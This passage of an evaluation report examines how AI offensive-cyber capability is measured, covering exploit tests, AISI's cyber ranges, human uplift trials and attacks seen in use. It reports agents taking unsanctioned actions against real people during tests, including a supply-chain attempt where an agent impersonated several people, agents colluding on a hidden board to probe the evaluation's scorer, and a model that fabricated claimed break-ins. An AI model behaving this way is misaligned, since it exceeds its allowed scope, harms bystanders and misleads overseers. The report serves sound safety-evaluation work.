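Jin, Fu and Li arrived at this zero by comparing the models' code with their own solutions and counting the errors that would stop it from working. They don't describe running the code against the vulnerable programs, so the zero shouldn't be treated as a live-code result. The models also had no chance to learn from a failed run. In one exercise, every attempt contained the wrong amount of padding, which depends on where the program stores its data in memory. A person would normally find the right amount with a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as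 it runs. An agent with access to one might have corrected the mistake.

The zero success rate on the altered exercises was not a general limit for the models. GPT-4o failed all five of those exercises, but 27% of its exploits in PentestEval had the intended effect. The PentestEval tasks involved flaws in web applications and included a description of the specific flaw, whereas most of the teaching exercises required precise manipulation of a program's memory or timing. Reporting a single "exploit success rate" for each model would hide this difference.

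Current models are also much more capable than those in either study. The newest model in PentestEval dates from August 2025. OpenAI now rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, a level that includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A model at that level would be unlikely to fail all five exercises, so it is very unsafe to assume that the old score of zero still holds for frontier models. But the rating isn't a score on these exercises, so it doesn't show how far success rates on them have risen. Rerunning the exercises with a current model would take little effort, but the tester would need to give it a debugger, run each exploit against the vulnerable program and check its effect.

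## Attacks on practice networks and the risks of running them

A working exploit may get an intruder into one machine. To steal a company's research, the intruder also has to find out what else is on the network, obtain passwords, move from machine to machine and recover when something goes wrong. On a cyber range, testers can see whether an agent can do all this on real machines and software that nobody depends on.

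### What a range adds to running one program

Later steps on a range depend on earlier ones, so small weaknesses add up. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time but can't retry. If the steps are independent, the agent will finish about 3% of its attacks:

$$0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$$

If the agent notices each failure and can retry once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the agent finishes about 72% of its attacks. A test that runs one program once would miss this difference because it gives the agent no chance to recover from a failure.

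Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes this weakness in its benchmark *CyScenarioBench*. Models often write code or analyse a network well, but fail when they have to put such tasks in order or fix errors they caused. Irregular concludes that testing the tasks separately underestimates the risk. For an agent working alone, separate tests seem more likely to overestimate it, since a model that can't join the steps together is less dangerous than its scores on the individual steps suggest.

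The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found that its narrow tasks and its ranges can give different results. One open-weight model, which anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges.

A range can also have an end state that is easy to verify. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, the agent has to recover the password hash of a particular administrator account. The hash is a scrambled form of the password that the agent can't realistically guess. Graders can check the hash instead of judging whether the attack looks convincing, and a program that finishes without errors but achieves nothing earns no credit.

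### Ten runs on a 32-step range

AISI's best-known range is The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

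Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs must have averaged about 18, close to the average for Opus 4.6. Much of the improvement therefore came from the three complete runs, and the average alone doesn't show this.

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Digital Watch had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

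Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about the underlying success rate. One standard way to estimate it is the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of runs, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the interval extends from 11% to 60%.

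| Result on The Last Ones | Finished | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |

All four intervals overlap. If the two Mythos checkpoints were equally capable and had nine successes between them in twenty runs, a gap of three or more successes would arise by chance about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the later checkpoint is better. It probably is better, since it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that the earlier one had failed.

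Ten runs are much better at establishing that an attack is possible. One verified completion shows that the model can do it in that setting, and an attacker who fails can try again. (On a real network, though, the early failures might alert someone.)

### When the setup causes the failure

A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one, because the model may have been held back by its scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts.

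An early example is a ransomware exercise in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024). Two versions of Llama 3, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, tried to break into a Windows virtual machine with known flaws. They were good at finding open ports and network services, but they never got into the machine in a total of 43 runs. Both models are now very old, and the result applies only to these models with the fairly simple scaffold they used.

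In *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Autonomously Execute Multi-host Network Attacks*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested how much the scaffold matters. They built ten practice networks of 25 to 50 machines. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models couldn't carry out the attacks autonomously with existing methods, including one from CYBERSECEVAL 3.

The researchers then gave the models Incalmo, software that operates between the model and the network. The model chooses a broad action, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and Incalmo turns it into detailed commands. Models using Incalmo achieved at least some of the attack's goals on nine of the ten networks. Even small models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku achieved all the goals on five networks.

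The models had therefore failed earlier mostly because they lacked a reliable way to carry out their plans, and those failures didn't show that they were unable to plan an attack. But Incalmo contains its human designers' expertise, so the success depended on both the model and the software. An attacker with the same model but no such software might still fail. The study also doesn't show that Llama 3 would have succeeded in the ransomware exercise with Incalmo.

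The amount of text a model may process, measured in tokens, can have a similar effect. AISI normally limits its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare results over time. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth every time. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the limit of 100 million tokens.

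A model may also fail before it reaches the part of a range that tests the skill being measured. The Cooling Tower range tests attacks on industrial control systems, but the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office network. As AISI pointed out, this didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers can recognise such cases if they record the step at which each run stopped.

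### A harder range, solved at the first attempt

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a practice network that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators, and software that looks for malicious activity on individual machines.

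The Last Ones has a planted route for an attacker to find, but AISI deliberately didn't put one into Zero Energy. This makes Zero Energy more like a real network, but if every model fails, the reason may be that the range has no solution. A planted route works like the positive control in RedCode, where the researchers first confirmed that each task could succeed.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) resolved that doubt. Both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports 12 of 12 successful runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an infrastructure fault. The 95% interval for 12 of 12 runs from 76% to 100%, so this result is much more conclusive than 3 of 10.

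The two Astra models can't be distinguished by success rate, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, whereas GPT-6 Astra's successful runs had medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Given an objective and no hints, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. This behavior, which AISI hadn't seen on its earlier ranges, suggests that the newest models need less help from software like Incalmo.

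GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is now easier to interpret because the range is clearly solvable. But Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports that AISI said Sol might succeed with more time, more computing power or a different setup.

A misconfigured router also gave the models an unintended advantage by letting them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. They still had no login details, but the range no longer tested how they would get into the network. AISI plans to fix this and to test agents from starting points both outside and inside the network.

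The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI worries that models could become able to solve new ranges before it finishes building them. When every new model completes a range, testers can still compare the models' speed and cost, but they can no longer tell how much harder a target the models could handle.

### What ranges leave out

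The most important omission is an active defender. The Last Ones has none, and Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines but no security team or AI system responding to incidents. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, and defenders on a well-monitored network would have had that long to notice the attack.

Of the six factors that make up a working attack, these ranges provide evidence about the intended effect but little about success against a defended target. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that tests include active defenders, and AISI has said it will work on ranges with monitoring and real-time response. Human defenders make a test harder to repeat, because one team may notice an intrusion that another would miss. The score would then depend partly on the defenders, so testers would have to keep the defence the same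 when comparing models.

*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring as one weakness of capture-the-flag challenges, in which an attacker exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. AISI relied on adapted versions of public challenges before it built its own ranges. So far, its published ranges have improved more on the length and complexity of an attack than on the response to it.

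Ranges can also be harder to break into than real networks. Zero Energy has no real users whose mistakes could help an intruder, and no neglected old systems to exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it may be more secure than many live business networks. He also said the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK business networks on their own.

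The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' ability on the range, since a better scaffold or a larger budget could improve their results. But the findings don't establish a minimum success rate on real networks. Besides the router mistake and the missing defenders, AISI had turned off some Windows protections and used software without the latest security updates.

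AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) states that the results therefore don't reflect performance with the safeguards on, as in public use. They measure the models' capability. To estimate what an ordinary user could obtain, a tester would have to test the public version on the same range, including realistic attempts to get past its safeguards.

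The capability result may still be a useful warning about what people will be able to get later. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to six months behind the leading ones, and expected open models to reach comparable cyber capabilities during 2027. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer doesn't have to get past a company's classifiers.

### Real targets attacked during tests

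AISI used to give agents on its ranges access to the live internet to find out what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. The agents could download tools, but they could also reach people who had nothing to do with the test.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs in July 2026. The runs covered seven models and two ranges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The worst of these was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an agent proposed malicious changes to open-source software and posed as several different people to press the maintainer to accept them. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm.

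AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so they hadn't escaped from their sandbox. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, and the agents' instructions didn't forbid them to act against outsiders or deceive people. In some runs, the instructions were also wrong and led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But these errors don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

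The figures imply that Mythos 5 acted out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and Sol in 1 of 35. These rates are poor estimates of how often each model would act out of scope in general, partly because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity.

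This also affects how testers should count successes, because a confidence interval like the one for 3 of 10 assumes that one run doesn't help the next. RAND similarly saw one model save time and money by using progress a different model had already made. Testers can restore every machine on a range between runs, but they can't undo everything a run changed on the internet.

The unsanctioned actions started on 25 July. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs in real time.

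OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the public internet in tests that Irregular had intended to isolate. Irregular's chief executive said the isolation controls hadn't been configured for those tests and that the company corrected the mistake the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). In July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

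In a separate incident that month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Agents in such tests therefore shouldn't be able to reach the scorer or one another unless the test requires it. If an agent learns how to satisfy the scorer directly, a high score no longer shows that it completed the assigned attack.

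### What isolation costs in realism

Testers can prevent most of this harm by isolating the range, but each precaution removes something that a real attacker would have or meet.

| Precaution | What it protects | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines (computers simulated in software) | The tester's own systems | Some security features that don't work well on virtual machines |
| No internet access | Everyone outside the test | Looking things up, downloading tools and using outside services |
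| Access to approved sites only | Everyone except the users of those sites | Any resource that the tester didn't expect the agent to need |
| Dummy companies, people and websites | Real people whom an agent might deceive or attack | The way real people and services would respond |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Anyone whom the agent starts to target | Whatever would have happened after the run stopped |

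Isolation can also make an attack easier. Zero Energy's Windows machines were virtual, and one set of security features didn't work well with AISI's nested virtualisation (virtual machines running inside other virtual machines), so AISI turned those features off. This removed an obstacle the agent might have faced on a real network.

Blocking the internet usually makes a test harder for the agent, since it takes away tools and information. An agent that fails on an isolated range may only have needed something it couldn't download, so a success is more convincing than a failure. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, and both Astra models still solved it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also monitored the models' actions separately to keep them within the test.

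Testers can compromise by giving agents local copies of common tools or letting them visit a short list of sites. The list has to limit what agents can do on each site as well as which sites they can reach. In the July incident, agents used GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to contact real people and propose malicious changes. An agent with read-only access could still download a tool but couldn't post anything.

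Dummy targets are safe to deceive, but their responses are only as realistic as the tester makes them. The attack on the open-source project failed because a real person was suspicious. If the maintainer had been a script that accepted every change, the attack would have succeeded. AISI's later study of supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra, in which a language model played the maintainers, had a milder version of this problem.

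Clear instructions, such as the added sentence about scope in that study, reduce realism much less. But they don't stop every attempt, and AISI now argues that containment shouldn't depend on relying on a model to stay within its limits. It is building finer network controls and live monitoring, and adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. It will also require a specific justification for internet access. Testers often don't need internet access to find out whether an agent can take over a network, and they can study how the agent treats outsiders in a separate simulation.

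## Controlled trials with human participants

A cyber range tests what a model can do alone. AISI's December test on Zero Energy didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, as Help Net Security notes. To measure that, researchers recruit people and randomly assign each of them to work with or without a model. Both groups attempt the same task and can use a search engine and other ordinary tools. The difference in success between the groups estimates the model's uplift.

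### Why the comparison needs a control group

Suppose 40% of people who have a model break into a practice machine. If 38% of comparable people succeed with only a search engine, the model adds two percentage points, but if only 5% do, it adds 35. Running the model's code wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the code is the same in both. It also wouldn't show whether a novice can ask for the right program, start it and work out what to do when it fails.

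Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. At the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, a hacking competition, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Anyone who simply compared the rankings would credit the agents with skill those teams already had. Hack The Box, which ran the event, doesn't claim the agents caused the high rankings.

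An earlier Hack The Box event, NeuroGrid, gave 120 AI-assisted teams and 958 human-only teams the same 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that about 73% of the AI-assisted teams and 46% of the human-only teams finished at least one challenge. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The smaller gap among the top teams could mean that AI helps weaker hackers more, but it could also mean that many casual entrants signed up for the human-only category, since teams registered as one kind or the other.

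Even in a well-run trial, the control group may get help from AI, which would make the two groups more alike and cause the trial to underestimate uplift. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI-written answers and that participants can use a chatbot at home. It suggests restricting which search engines and sites the control group can use.

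Researchers also have to decide which kind of help they are measuring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) accepts "uplift" as a word for the change in people's performance that AI access causes, but avoids the colloquial label for studies of that change because the label doesn't specify the study design, the exact quantity being estimated or the direction of the effect. In a study at Amazon, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. The researchers measured separately how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and how much it helped them revise one they had already written.

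By one measure, the model gave expert-level instructions across these domains, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological plans. Grading the output alone would have given a more alarming result. Some of the improvement in revised plans could have come from having more time to work on them, because everyone who revised a plan had the model in the second session and the control group didn't take part in that session. A group that revised without the model would have separated the two effects.

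### The CYBERSECEVAL 3 trial

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) describes a June 2023 experiment in which people with differing technical experience played cyber war games using either a chatbot or a search engine.

For CYBERSECEVAL 3, Wan and colleagues tested 62 volunteers from Meta. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but didn't specialize in security. Each person spent an hour on a hacking challenge without a language model, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B available. The researchers recorded how long people took and how many phases of the attack they completed. A typical attack had four phases: exploring the network, finding a flaw, exploiting it and gaining greater control of the machine.

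With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and spent about 9 minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved under 2 minutes on each. None of the differences in completion was statistically significant, and no novice finished a whole challenge in the hour with the model or the hour without it. A typical attack has four phases, so the novices' 22% increase amounts to less than one extra phase per person.

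The study wasn't randomised, since everyone worked without the model first. Participants could have learned something in the first hour that helped them in the second, which would make the model look more useful than it was. But some were short of time in the second hour because of scheduled meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers, which could make it look less useful. Having half the participants use the model first would have balanced out much of the order effect.

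Wan and colleagues acknowledge that participants varied so much that the study could have detected only large effects. They describe the uplift as "negligible", which is too strong because the results are also consistent with a modest benefit for novices. The study is now mainly of historical interest because Llama 3 is an old model.

### A randomised trial with 2025 chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute later commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial, which Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people took part. Half had access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

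Each of the three attack chains was a sequence of steps that made up a complete attack. Almost nobody completed the two harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate with AI access was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among participants with more technical experience. The estimates of uplift for completing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant.

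Novices benefited most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going, but didn't improve every later step equally. Such help could still matter outside a trial, since someone who gets past the start might finish after several more days of work.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were not statistically significant, and they would be weaker evidence than the completion rates even if they were. Random assignment makes the groups with and without AI comparable at the start, but the people who finish in each group may not be comparable. For example, if AI helps some slower participants finish at all, their times can make the AI group's average look worse.

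Refusals also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI access had at least one query refused, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of everyone with access, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial could therefore have underestimated how much the same models would help someone who knew how to bypass the refusals.

### How many people a trial needs

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

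$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the success rate without the model and $p_2$ is the rate with it. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power.

A trial needs about 430 people in each group to detect a model that doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%. To detect an 18-point improvement, like the one among RAND's novices, it needs about 96 in each group if a fifth of participants would have succeeded without the model. RAND's trial had 157 participants, and only some were novices. With so few people, an inconclusive result is unsurprising and doesn't show that the models gave no help.

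The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of participants. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience on a common procedure with bacteria. Three of the five who had ChatGPT o1 completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model had no effect, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

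The researchers report that three of the five people in the control group had succeeded after two attempts, but they also write that only one more succeeded on the second attempt, which would make the total two. When most people can finish the task without a model, a model can do little to raise the success rate. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a task that very few people in the control group can complete.

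This advice works only if people with the model can complete the task. If nobody in either group can, as nearly happened on RAND's harder chains, the trial is again unlikely to detect uplift. A better suggestion in the same paper is to divide the task into independent segments and let everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. Researchers can then see where the model helps without relying on the few people who finish the whole task. Progress on a segment isn't a completed attack, so researchers should report both.

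### Biology at a desk and in a laboratory

Researchers have studied human uplift more extensively in biology. Developers also run controlled uplift trials, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. Two academic studies from 2026 are useful here because one tested novices at computers and the other tested them in a real laboratory.

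Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult questions and coding problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had also answered four of the question sets without AI, and novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-week trial with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The five tasks represented the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with LLM access succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without.

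| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with technical backgrounds who could program | 153 people, mostly undergraduates, about half from biological fields |
| Assignment | The 10 alternated between conditions; the 47 each worked in one | Random, with 77 people given models and 76 not |
| Work | Questions and coding tasks, taking up to 13 hours | Hands-on work in up to 39 four-hour sessions |
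| Outcome | Accuracy of the answers | Completing all three core tasks |
| Result | 4.16 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Models | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 | Mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |

The two intervals don't quite overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the ratios. But one ratio compares average accuracy on separate questions, while the other compares how many people completed a long sequence in which a single failure meant missing the target. The participants also differed, and the computer-based study didn't assign all of them at random. A clean comparison would have the same kinds of people plan a procedure and then carry it out, with and without a model.

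The laboratory trial also doesn't rule out a real benefit. By the formula above, with 76 people in each group and 6.6% succeeding without a model, it had 80% power only if models raised success to at least about 22%. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance. They estimated that a model would make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a moderate loss, no effect and a substantial gain, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85%.

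People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the control group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The first pair of figures is the fairer comparison because it includes the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, counted as failures. Leaving them out could make the groups less comparable if having a model affected who kept attending.

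The control group in this trial could use ordinary websites and videos, but the researchers blocked language models on its computers and network. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and participants with access to language models rated it above any single model. A test of the models' written answers would not have shown how the models compared with free videos.

One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. The models also often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials, so participants with models requested materials sooner but weren't noticeably more likely to request the right ones. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reported that wrong advice was frequent in the participants' conversations and that 2026 models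 gave more accurate advice. More accurate models could therefore provide more uplift in a new trial, but better advice doesn't show how many novices would succeed in the laboratory.

In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting the best available answers or didn't always recognise them. A model's own score can therefore overestimate how much it helps a particular user. Refusals don't seem to have been the main problem, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

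### How far this carries over to software

Biology is a poor guide to how quickly someone can recover from a model's mistake in software. In a laboratory, a novice may wait days to learn that a procedure has failed, and still not know why. A program can fail within a second and produce an error message, which the novice can give to a chatbot or an agent can act on by itself.

In the RAND trial, however, most participants failed the harder challenges even with a chatbot's help. They could run commands and see the results immediately, and they had eight hours for the challenges. But they had to decide what to ask, copy commands and results between the chatbot and the machine, and notice when the advice was wrong.

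RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a coding agent that runs commands itself, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and intervened only minimally, to deal with frozen processes.

The original participants provide a useful baseline, although this wasn't another randomised trial. Almost none of them could complete the harder challenges unaided, so a novice who can operate the agent as the researchers did would gain a great deal on these tasks. Whether novices can do that is untested, and some might struggle to install the software or fail to notice that a process had frozen. It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from using newer models rather than letting them run commands, because RAND changed both at once.

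Given the experiment, neither the weak uplift from 2025 chatbots nor the laboratory result is a safe estimate of the uplift from current coding agents. The experiment is evidence that uplift could be large on undefended practice targets. But on a real network, an exploit can fail without any useful error message. Quick feedback also helps less with steps that depend on other people, such as persuading an employee to give up a password.

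No randomised cyber trial of the 2026 agents appears to be public. A useful trial would randomly give novices a search engine, a chatbot or an agent, with the same model behind the chatbot and the agent. Comparing the chatbot and agent groups would show how much the ability to run code adds, and the search-engine group would show how much people could do without the model. Researchers could run the trial with and without the public safeguards to measure how much of the uplift the safeguards prevent.

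## Evidence from attacks and malware found in use

In real attacks, the attackers choose the targets, whereas researchers choose them in trials and on practice networks. Investigators can sometimes tell whether AI-assisted code reached a defended organisation and worked there, which is the step the tests provide least evidence about. But they learn only about attacks that somebody noticed, and they can't rerun an attack without the model to see how much difference it made.

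### Unit 42's 405 samples

Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examines 405 malware files with some connection to AI. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered the files from VirusTotal, published research and its own malware-analysis service, then looked for them in records from its customers' computers and firewalls. Only 12 of the 405, or 3%, had appeared on a protected customer machine. About 15 to 20 had appeared among the files that customers' systems sent for analysis.

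Unit 42 sorts the rest into three groups but doesn't count how many files belong to each:

- The largest group is proof-of-concept and research code. Some of these programs attack only the machine they run on, and some demand ransom at a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money.
- Security teams and testing companies submitted the second group to check whether their defences would detect publicly reported AI malware.
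- The third group is conventional malware with AI branding, such as a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename.

The 12 files found on customers' machines are not all AI-written either. Eight are versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program. Several researchers believe its developer wrote part of it with a language model. (Unit 42's text mentions seven versions, but its list of files has eight, which brings the total to 12.) Unit 42 also cites the pace of development, seven versions in six days, as evidence of AI use, but this is weak evidence because a programmer can rebuild the same code with small changes many times in a day.

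For the other four files, Unit 42 gives no specific evidence that AI wrote the code, so even the 3% includes some ordinary malware. It included one file because it arrived with AI-branded lures, and another because it came at the end of an attack that had used AI earlier. The most widespread of the 12 was a fake recipe app with a backdoor, which was found at more than 50 organisations.

The figure may also be far too low for current attacks. The records from customers' computers run from December 2024 to June 2025, and the other records also end in June 2025, 14 months before publication. They therefore exclude any file that began to circulate after that, and any file that reached only organisations that don't buy Palo Alto Networks' products.

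Unit 42 reports that those products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer, and concludes that the AI component "does not evade detection". The company sells those products, and its collection also contained only files that somebody had already recognised as malware or as a test of malware. A malicious program that nobody had recognised wouldn't have been among the 405, so a perfect detection record on these files is much weaker evidence than it seems.

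It is still quite credible that most of the AI malware in public collections was experimental in mid-2025. But such collections are weak evidence about attacks in which an AI agent types commands and uses existing tools, because these attacks may leave no new malware to collect.

### Attacks carried out by agents

Anthropic reported the best-known early case in November 2025. A group it calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to PwC's *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks*, Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80 to 90% of the operations without human intervention.

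Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results. An LLM judge reading Claude's account of its progress could have credited it with break-ins that never happened.

In July 2026, Unit 42 described an attacker who sent an instruction over Telegram to an agent based on DeepSeek and apparently left it to work alone. The agent found 84 installations of one program and identified a vulnerable one, but its exploit failed because the target didn't have the necessary settings. It then chose a more widely used program, probed about 40 installations and found three running vulnerable versions. The exploit for those versions needed a web form that worked without a login, and the agent never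 found one.

Unit 42 argues that the attacks failed narrowly, since targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That is true of each target, but real targets are difficult partly because of their settings. A tester using a replica built to be vulnerable would have enabled whatever the exploit required, and the same code might have passed.

Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) summarises Unit 42's report on 25 operations that targeted at least 19 organisations in August and September. The attackers used Cairn, open-source software that lets a model choose an action, run it, record the result and choose again. They gained access or took data at 10 of the organisations, often after typing little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. At an American teachers' union, the software recorded access to more than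 a million member records.

The attackers used versions of GLM and DeepSeek, and neither model refused, so a difference in compliance can't explain why some operations succeeded and others failed. When a target was hard to compromise, the attackers switched from DeepSeek V4 Flash to V4 Pro, apparently to get more capability.

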